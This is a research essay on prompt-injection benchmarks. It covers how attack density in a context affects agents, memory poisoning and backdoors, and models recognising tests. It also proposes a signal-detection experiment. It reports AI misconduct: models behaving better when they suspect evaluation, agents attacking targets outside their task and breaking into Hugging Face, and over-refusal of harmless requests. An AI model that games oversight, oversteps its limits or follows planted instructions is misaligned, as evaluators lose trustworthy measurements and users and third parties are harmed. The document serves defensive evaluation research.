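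Closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials, and small models in 5%. Even a long run of such pages might therefore give an agent little reason for suspicion. However, the models had been asked for a summary, not a security check, and may have noticed more injections than they mentioned.

### Why the average does not apply to every agent

Injections are spread unevenly across sites, and agents do not read pages at random. The 9,676 pages belong to 285 sites, an average of 34 pages per site. One template, an instruction for the AI to write a story about a given topic, appears on 1,463 pages across two sites. An agent that read 50 pages of one of those sites could encounter dozens of injections in a single session, though most agents would never visit it. Injections are rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, and more common on some kinds of site,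 such as job listings and shops.

Attackers can choose their victims, so the share of attacks varies more between inboxes than it would if attacks were scattered at random. Suppose one inbox in 10,000 contains ten planted emails among fifty, and the rest contain none. Across all inboxes, one email in 50,000 is an attack. If the same number of attacks were scattered at random, about one inbox in 1,000 would contain a planted email, and almost none would contain two. The deployment attack rate is the same in both cases, but an agent would face an in-context share of 20% only in the first.

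By contrast, one instruction planted in a popular shared document can reach every agent that opens it, which puts a single attack in each of many contexts. How easily an attacker can plant an instruction also varies. Zhan and colleagues contrast a product review on Amazon, which almost anyone can write, with a note shared among a few people. Common Crawl contains neither inboxes nor private documents, so the web estimate is weak evidence of how common attacks are in them.

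### Where attacks can accumulate

The share of attacks in the test set cannot explain a high or low score on tests like InjecAgent and the Gray Swan competition. On AgentDojo, repeated copies of an attack within a case could in principle affect the score, but the share of cases that contain an attack (87%) could not. Earlier attacks could more plausibly have an effect when a context stays open, an agent keeps a memory, or a monitor reads many items together.

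Long sessions are the simplest example. An agent that handles a user's mail all day without a reset keeps every planted email in its context, along with its own responses. Debenedetti and colleagues also mention the risk that an injection in such a session could tell the agent to wait until a later task gives it the tools the attacker needs.

*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that when an agent read an injection but did not obey it, it ignored the instruction more often than it explicitly refused. If a model becomes more cautious because of its earlier refusals, as Wei and colleagues' experiments suggest, a session full of ignored attacks would protect it less than one full of refusals. *Where You Inject Matters* also tested all 24 possible orders in which the agent could read its sources, for a total of 1,440 tests, and found that the attack success rate varied little with how early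 the agent reached the injection.

Persistent memory can carry an attack into later sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies planted text that an agent saves as a memory and acts on later. The overall success rate is the product of three rates:

success = (rate of saving) × (rate of retrieval once saved) × (rate of use once retrieved).

If the attack's three steps had hypothetical success rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, the whole attack would succeed 12% of the time. Putting every memory into the context would remove the retrieval step and raise the rate to 24%, provided the agent used the memory just as often. An attacker who plants many memories can therefore fill a session's context with them, even if the agent reads no other hostile content in that session.

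*EvolvAttack* (2026) tested a backdoor attack on an agent with a memory, which ran on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads text and images. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, triggered in this case by a visual mark in the input. The researchers raised the share of inputs with the mark from 10% to 100% in five steps. The attack success rate over the latest 20 interactions rose with that share, whichever of three methods the agent used to retrieve its memories.

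This resembles how many-shot jailbreaking weakens a model's resistance, but a backdoor is not a planted instruction that the model could recognise and refuse. The share of attacks also rose over time, so the agent had more attacks in its memory at later levels regardless of the current share. If the success rate counted interactions without the mark, it would have risen even with no change in how the agent responded to the mark.

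The share of attacks in a test set carries over most directly into a model's context when the model monitors agent runs in batches. Suppose an operator has one model check the records of 50 runs in a single prompt. If half the runs in each test batch are attacks, each prompt contains 25 attacks, whereas in ordinary use nearly every prompt would contain none. The monitor's detection and false-alarm rates might therefore be different in use than in the test. The operator can avoid this problem by checking each run in a separate context, or measure it by testing the monitor on batches with a realistic share of attacks.

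## Whether models take attack-filled contexts for tests

An agent that finds planted instructions in half its emails might conclude that someone is testing it. If it behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, its score will overstate its robustness in ordinary use. Suspecting a real attacker would also raise its score, but that suspicion would protect a user whose inbox really was under attack.

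A model cannot tell from the number of attacks whether it is in a test or a besieged real inbox. In the earlier example, one real inbox in a million is besieged, and half of its emails are attacks. Suppose that one context in 10,000 is a test with the same share of attacks. After five attacks in ten emails, an ideal reasoner should be 99% sure that it is in a test, because such tests are a hundred times as common as besieged inboxes. If other details of the inbox are 1,000 times as probable in real use as in a test, the chance of a test drops to 8% and the chance of a real siege rises to 84%.

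In both cases the reasoner should expect about half of further emails to be attacks, so it has almost the same reason to suspect the next one. If it recognises a test, it also has a separate reason for caution, because an evaluator may be watching. That second reason disappears when the setting looks real. The table shows the predicted change in caution relative to a realistic inbox with one attack.

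| Inbox | If the model suspects attackers | If the model behaves better under test |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic, many attacks | More cautious | Little change, provided the model still believes the inbox is real |
| Artificial, one attack | Little change | More cautious |
| Artificial, many attacks | More cautious | More cautious |

Recognizing a test could affect a model's scores even on InjecAgent and in the Gray Swan competition, where each context holds only one attack. The first row of the table is the hardest to test, because even a real inbox can look artificial when it contains many attacks.

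### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Researchers measure it by asking the model whether it is being tested, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or examining its internal activity.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of chats and agent runs came from evaluations (413 records) or real use (333 records). The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, since a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. Voiced awareness gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without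 mentioning it.

Even the best of these models would often mistake real use for a test. An AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to a d' of about 1.7 if the scores for tests and real sessions follow bell curves of equal width. With its threshold at the midpoint, such a model would correctly identify 81% of tests but also mistake 19% of real sessions for tests. If it behaved better whenever it classified a session as a test, it would also behave better in those real sessions.

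Smaller open models are worse at recognizing tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 chat transcripts. Of these, 24 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Within a family, training a model to follow instructions raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

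Much of this ability to recognise tests came from recognising their format. Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which tests and real use could each have benchmark-style or casual wording. On these, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. Such models might take a single attack for a test if it is in a benchmark's usual format, yet fail to recognise a test made of many casually worded attacks.

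A model's internal activity can reveal more than its answers do. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish testing from deployment. The probe they chose for further work had an AUROC of 0.816 on a standard set of questions, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length. They then applied the probe to four collections of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception, and it classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in the four collections as test-like.

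The probe also tended to rate scripted conversations as more test-like when the assistant in them was deceptive than when it was honest. Models may therefore take misconduct in the context as a sign of a test, and planted instructions might have the same effect. However, Nguyen and colleagues consider the finding tentative and did not test prompt injections.

In one of Nayan and colleagues' experiments, rewording the prompts cut Gemma-2-9B's accuracy at recognising tests from 58% to 34%, but a probe on its internal activity kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. As with Laubrock's models, the internal activity contained the information even when the answers did not reflect it. An agent's failure to mention that it is being tested is therefore weak evidence that it has not detected the test.

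### Whether recognition makes a model safer

Several studies have found that models refuse more often, or score as safer, when their reasoning mentions a test. Recognizing the test may not be the cause, because the most blatantly harmful requests may be the easiest both to refuse and to identify as tests. Experiments that change whether the model believes it is being tested give better evidence, but their results conflict.

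Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings. Average compliance was 18.0% with no added framing, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models complied less only because they took the prompt for a test, calling the situation real should not have lowered compliance too. Perhaps both framings made the answer seem more consequential, or perhaps models treated the claim that the situation was real as another sign of a test.

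Across models, those that were best at recognising tests changed their behaviour least when the framing changed (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was still −0.77 after controlling for model size, so size does not explain it. It was the only significant result among 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness and its effects. A model's skill at recognising tests is therefore a poor guide to how much its safety score overstates how safely it behaves in use.

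One intervention had the opposite of the expected effect. When Nayan and colleagues shifted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B towards "evaluation", the success rate of harmful requests rose by 7.5 percentage points. Shifting it towards "deployment" lowered the rate by the same amount. Random shifts of the same size had no such effect.

Earlier work on other models found that suppressing evaluation awareness lowers refusals. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that makes this result less informative. They identified neurons, individual units inside a model, whose activity changed when the model's reasoning mentioned a test. They then held each neuron at its average level for the rest of the reasoning. Between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses had mentioned a test, depending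 on the model and benchmark, and fixing 5,000 neurons reduced this share to at most 1.4%.

In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the intervention also lowered refusals, even on questions where the model had never mentioned a test. Fixing 30,000 neurons cut the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of random neurons cut it only to 54.5%. Feng and colleagues then divided the overall fall in refusals among its possible causes:

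| Possible cause | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| Loss of the written remarks about a test | 4–10% at most |
| Loss of the neurons' direct contribution to refusal | 48–57% |
| Weaker unvoiced awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

About half of the fall thus came from neurons that both carry information about tests and directly promote refusal. Unvoiced awareness of being tested might account for much of the rest, but the experiment sets only an upper limit on its share. The written remarks themselves have little effect, so deleting them from an agent's context would probably not bring its behaviour much closer to how it acts in ordinary use.

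### What system cards report

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards, which now often include rates of voiced awareness. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research reports that Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples from Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum effort, though longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to mention a test. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned.

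OpenAI also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept the earlier part of each conversation and had each model produce the final turn with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original runs, which came from a mixture of models, was 0.76%, and these were false alarms because the work was real.

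Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra had about 57% fewer. Voiced awareness therefore cannot explain Astra's better result, although unvoiced awareness still could. In Claude Mythos, an internal measure found much more test awareness than the model's words suggested. According to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, including some where the model wrote nothing about it.

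Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI's November 2026 system card found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, while most alignment scores stayed about the same. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The two models differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot establish how much recognising a test affects the scores. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the independent evaluator METR (2026) said that a steep drop in observed misbehaviour in later models could increase its concern, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

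Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it decides that its actions have no real consequences. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not determine how much this influenced its actions.

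An agent that believes its setting is artificial can still cause real harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the incident, the agents had recognised that they were in a well-known public evaluation. In the reproduction, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its abilities, which led it to try solutions outside the scope of its task.

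A model's belief about what a test rewards may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. An agent that believes it is in a safety test has a reason to ignore a planted email, while one that believes its skill is being tested might treat the same email as part of the task. In the 1,680 agent runs searched for *Instrumental Choices* (2026), agents that clearly remarked on being tested usually refused or solved the task safely, but in one case the agent did what the test was meant to catch.

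### Recognition on prompt-injection tests

No known study or system card reports how often agents recognise prompt-injection tests as tests, or measures how recognition changes with the number or crudeness of the attacks. All the evidence on how recognition affects resistance to injections is therefore by analogy.

Robustness scores are improving quickly. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. In OpenAI's own test of indirect injections, the average rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Astra also voiced awareness of being tested more often than Sol in the coding simulation, but this is weak evidence that recognising tests improved its injection scores. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker. Without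 recognition rates for the injection tests, nobody can tell how much recognition and training each contributed.

The closest existing test plants instructions on a simulated message board that an agent can find during a browsing task. The instructions encourage actions such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. Both models tested, Sol and Astra, found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

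OpenAI also searched the models' reasoning for what it calls oversight gaming, in which a model behaves well because it expects to be graded or monitored. In the message board test, it searched runs in which the agent found the board but did not follow the planted instructions. Across this test and two others, Astra reasoned about oversight more often than Sol in some cases and less often in others. OpenAI used a second model to interpret the reasoning, so the results cannot show that an agent would have obeyed if it had believed the board was real. OpenAI also did not report results for different numbers of planted instructions.

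The crudeness of an attack can greatly affect whether it succeeds. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested different planted texts on ten AgentDojo tasks, running each task four times per model. In one task, the agent has to refund the user's friend, who overpaid for dinner, and the planted text is in the subject line of the friend's payment. AgentDojo's standard attack poses as a message from the user, addresses the model by name, and requests a payment to an outside account before the refund. No model obeyed the standard attack in any of its 40 runs, but plainer instructions in the same place sometimes succeeded.

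The standard attack may have failed because it looked hostile or because it looked like part of a test. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so the models may also have learned to resist the attack in training. On InjecAgent's older agents, by contrast, making the attack more conspicuous usually made it more successful. Neither experiment measured whether the agents thought they were being tested, so we can't tell from the results whether they suspected an attacker or recognized a benchmark.

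## An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test the three views by ending every session with the same email and varying only what the agent has read and written before that email. No published study seems to do this with a current agent, but most of the parts needed for the experiment exist.

In the closest precedent, *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models act as judges, answering yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. Each question was asked either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, whose answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit reports that verdicts shifted towards the most common earlier answer by about five percentage points on average, and that five earlier questions had as much effect as fifty. But the earlier items were clearly good or clearly bad, so the mix of items and the mix of answers changed together. An experiment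 on agents needs to vary the attacks an agent has read separately from its replies to them.

### The last email

Suppose the agent handles a user's email. Each run starts from a prewritten session in which the agent has already handled a series of emails. The user then asks it to handle the newest one, and a tool returns the text, so the agent reads it in every run. In half the runs, this email contains the target attack, a formatted block with an instruction to forward the user's bank statement to an outside address. In the other half, the block has the same formatting, length and position, but contains only a notice that the next statement will be ready on Friday. The agent cannot react to this even split because each run has a fresh context.

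The second version is a look-alike of the kind Kale and Vishwanath used. A third ending, such as the request they used to bring a laptop to a workshop, would show whether extra suspicion also affects ordinary office mail.

Conversations that end with a harmless request matter because earlier bad requests can cause a model to refuse it. *The Violation State* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused harmless requests in threads that contained earlier problematic ones. In 13 of 30 such threads, ChatGPT attributed the refusal to the earlier requests, although a model's account of its own refusals is weak evidence of their cause.

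The agent also needs a way to raise an alarm, such as a tool that holds an email until the user has checked it. Using the tool counts as a detection on the target attack and as a false alarm on the look-alike. The researcher scores attack success separately, by checking whether the agent forwarded the statement. In a copy of the session, the agent instead rates from 0 to 100 how likely the email is to be an attack. A threshold shift alone can change d' when the underlying bell curves have unequal widths, and the AUROC of these ratings can show whether that happened.

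Crashed runs and runs in which the agent does nothing need their own categories. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) found that Agent Security Bench, a widely used test, reported an attack success rate of 0% for runs in which the model server had rejected every request. For one agent, in 69% of the attacks that a defence stopped, the agent called no tools.

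### What comes before it

The attack share counts only the earlier emails. A context cannot hold a fraction of an attack, so a 1% share needs at least 100 earlier emails, while a 5% share needs 20 and a 50% share needs two. Sessions of three lengths would contain these numbers of attacks:

| Earlier emails | 0% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Not possible | 1 | 5 | 10 |
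| 100 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| 500 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 250 |

Three conditions contain five attacks each, at shares of 1%, 5% and 25%. If only the number of attacks matters, these conditions should give the same result. If only the share matters, results should be the same down each column, and if only the session length matters, they should be the same along each row. Emails of about 100 tokens would keep the longest session near 50,000 tokens, half the length at which *When Refusals Fail* found that agents' performance had dropped sharply.

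The 0% column, where all earlier turns are harmless, serves as a control because Jordan found that even a harmless question can change later refusals. Some runs should also present the last email with no earlier turns, to measure the effect of having any history.

The experiment uses prewritten replies to vary whether the agent's earlier answers show refusal, compliance or neither, while keeping the attacks the same. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, the share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% to roughly 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation. Earlier harmful requests, partial concessions and unsafe answers had accumulated together, so we can't tell from this result which of them caused the drop.

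The earlier attacks either resemble the target or differ from it in wording and aim. The setting also varies, from realistic names, threads and tool outputs to obvious placeholders. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates signs of a test in the task from signs in the environment. This experiment has to keep the task the same, so it can vary only the environment. Asking a copy of the agent whether it is in a test would check whether the setting changes how much the agent suspects one.

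Each run should use a new random sample of earlier emails in a new random order, since order alone changed many verdicts in Xie and Alanwar's batch-swapping experiments. On Agent Security Bench, Bounite and Iklassov raised the attack success rate by up to 19 percentage points by reversing the sorted order of the tools. When they averaged over six random orders per condition, they detected an artificial three-point effect in all 2,000 simulated comparisons. When they compared single runs, they detected it in only 29.5% of comparisons for one agent.

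The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, should stay fixed because *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that changing it affects more than the threshold.

### What each view predicts

Attacks could weaken an agent's resistance in three ways, each of which would produce different results. The predictions below assume that the share of attacks among the earlier emails rises while the last email stays the same.

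| Explanation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Threshold | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent becomes more suspicious | Rises | Rises | Same | Falls | Falls |
| Resistance weakens because the agent suspects less | Falls | Falls | Same | Rises | Rises |
| Resistance weakens because the agent tells attacks apart less well | Falls | Rises | Falls | Same | Rises |
| Resistance weakens because the agent obeys attacks it recognises | Same | Same | Same | Same | Rises |
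| The gap is only arithmetic | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The other factors help separate the remaining explanations. If the agent becomes suspicious of an attacker, its suspicion should grow even when the session shows no replies to the earlier attacks, as long as it recognised them. If it imitates its own record, compliant replies should lower its resistance and refusals should raise it. If it behaves better because it suspects a test, the effect should shrink in the realistic setting. If it learns what to look for, as people did in Becker and colleagues' probe trials, its d' should rise, but mainly when the earlier attacks resemble the target.

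One equation can estimate the threshold and d' together:

P(alarm) = Φ(d' × s − c).

Here Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, s is +½ for the attack and −½ for the look-alike, and c is the threshold measured from the midpoint. Each factor can change c, d' or both. If a cell has no alarms or only alarms, its z-value is infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this with a log-linear correction, which adds half an alarm to the count and one run to the total, so 0 in 200 becomes 0.5 in 201.

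The arithmetic view predicts no change, but finding no significant difference in a small study does little to support it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by fixing in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be noise. An agent study could use both methods. For example, it could conclude that the detection rate did not change only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within five percentage points of zero.

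### How many runs

To tell a detection rate p₁ from a rate p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. For 90% and 80%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses the same kind of approximation and offers simulations for cases that are not independent.

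About 200 attacked runs per condition are therefore enough for a ten-point change, but other questions need more:

| Aim | Runs per condition |
|---|---|
| Tell 90% detection from 80% | 200 |
| Tell a 5% false-alarm rate from 10% | 430 |
| Show that detection near 85% changes by less than 5 points | 870 |
| Tell 50% detection from 55%, a shift as small as Temkit's average | 1,560 |

Changes in d' are also harder to measure than changes in the threshold. With 200 attacks and 200 look-alikes per condition, a detection rate near 90% and a false-alarm rate near 5%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 0.27 for the threshold and 0.53 for d'. With a study of this size, researchers could detect a threshold shift, miss a real change in d', and wrongly conclude that only the threshold had moved.

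These numbers hold only if the runs are independent. Two hundred runs with one target attack can show how the agent treats that attack, but a general conclusion needs many target attacks, each tested in every condition. If runs that share an attack have correlation ρ, then m of them give only as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated ratings of the same item, so ten ratings gave only as much information as between one and two independent ratings.

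Comparing the same attack across conditions removes much of this problem, because the attack's difficulty affects both conditions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons when the cases are clustered. In Temkit's data, the shifts caused by the history had a within-item correlation of only 0.066. With 20 runs per attack, that correlation would raise the number of runs needed from 200 to about 450, spread over 23 attacks. A correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 2,100.

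Crossing every factor gives 140 conditions. With 200 attacks and 200 look-alikes in each condition, that is 56,000 runs per model. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 features of an agent's environment with a method that needs fewer runs. It set the features at random for each run and estimated each one's effect with a regression. This took over 600,000 samples for 23 models, or about 26,000 per model. The same method would work here if the regression allowed the effect of the attack share to depend on the agent's earlier replies.

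Scoring only the last email also avoids waiting for rare attacks. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, the agent would have to read two million emails to encounter 200 attacks. At that rate, nearly every real context contains no earlier attack, so a researcher can approximate these contexts with 200 sessions of 20 harmless emails followed by the target. That requires only 4,000 harmless emails. At a 1% share, this method saves little reading because 200 sessions still contain 20,000 earlier emails, but every session ends with the same attack in the same place.

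### What the design would miss

Hand-built inboxes lack the threads and sender histories of real ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser acknowledge a similar weakness in their lists of unrelated sentences, which may have made harmful content easier to find than in flowing text. Planting the attacks in copies of real mail, with permission, would help. The prewritten replies are also artificial, because the agent might never have written them. A smaller set of runs could let the agent write its own, but attacks and replies would no longer vary independently.

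Fixed attacks also understate what a determined attacker can do. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), a detector held the attack success rate on AgentDojo at 0.0% against fixed attacks, but the rate was 8.0% when the attacks adapted to the defence. *AgentLAB* (2026) found that attack success rose as attackers got more turns with the agent, and rose more gradually as they spent more steps refining their text. A sensible attacker would also send only one attack if sending many made the agent suspicious. A follow-up could have an automated attacker develop a separate target for each history, then compare the best results across histories.

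The target should be an attack that the agent sometimes catches and sometimes misses, because a strong model may detect nearly everything, which hides changes in its threshold. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation raises a 50% detection rate to 69%, a difference that takes about 100 runs per condition to establish. The same shift raises a 99% rate to only 99.8%, which takes more than 1,600 runs per condition. Temkit found a shift roughly twice as large on items where the model was unsure as on items where it always gave the same answer.

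Choosing such an attack can bias the result. If a researcher tries many attacks on agents with a clean history and keeps those that succeed, some will have succeeded by luck and will do worse in every later condition. The attack-filled histories would then seem to protect the agent. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing changes to their scenarios on randomly drawn combinations of features. A study of attack shares should likewise choose its target attacks using results from all the conditions, then collect new runs.

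### What a benchmark report should state

Existing benchmarks could make their results much easier to interpret by reporting a few more facts:

- How many attacks each context contains, among how many items and tokens, and whether the same attack appears more than once.
- Whether the evaluator resets the context between cases, and whether notes, memories or summaries survive the reset.
- Which harmless look-alikes the test includes. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), one detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, so results on ordinary text are a poor substitute.
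- The false-alarm rate for each type of harmless case, with its uncertainty. *AgentShield* (2026), which tests a system for detecting hijacked agents, gives a 95% interval based on 485 attack-free runs. These were 97 tasks run five times each. With no false alarms, the upper limit would be 0.8% if all the runs were independent, but 3.8% if the five runs of a task always agreed.
- How many runs crashed or ended without any action, and how the benchmark scored them.
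- Precision at several attack rates. Abbasi and colleagues suggest rates such as 1% to 10%, but an agent that mostly reads public web pages would need a much lower one as well.
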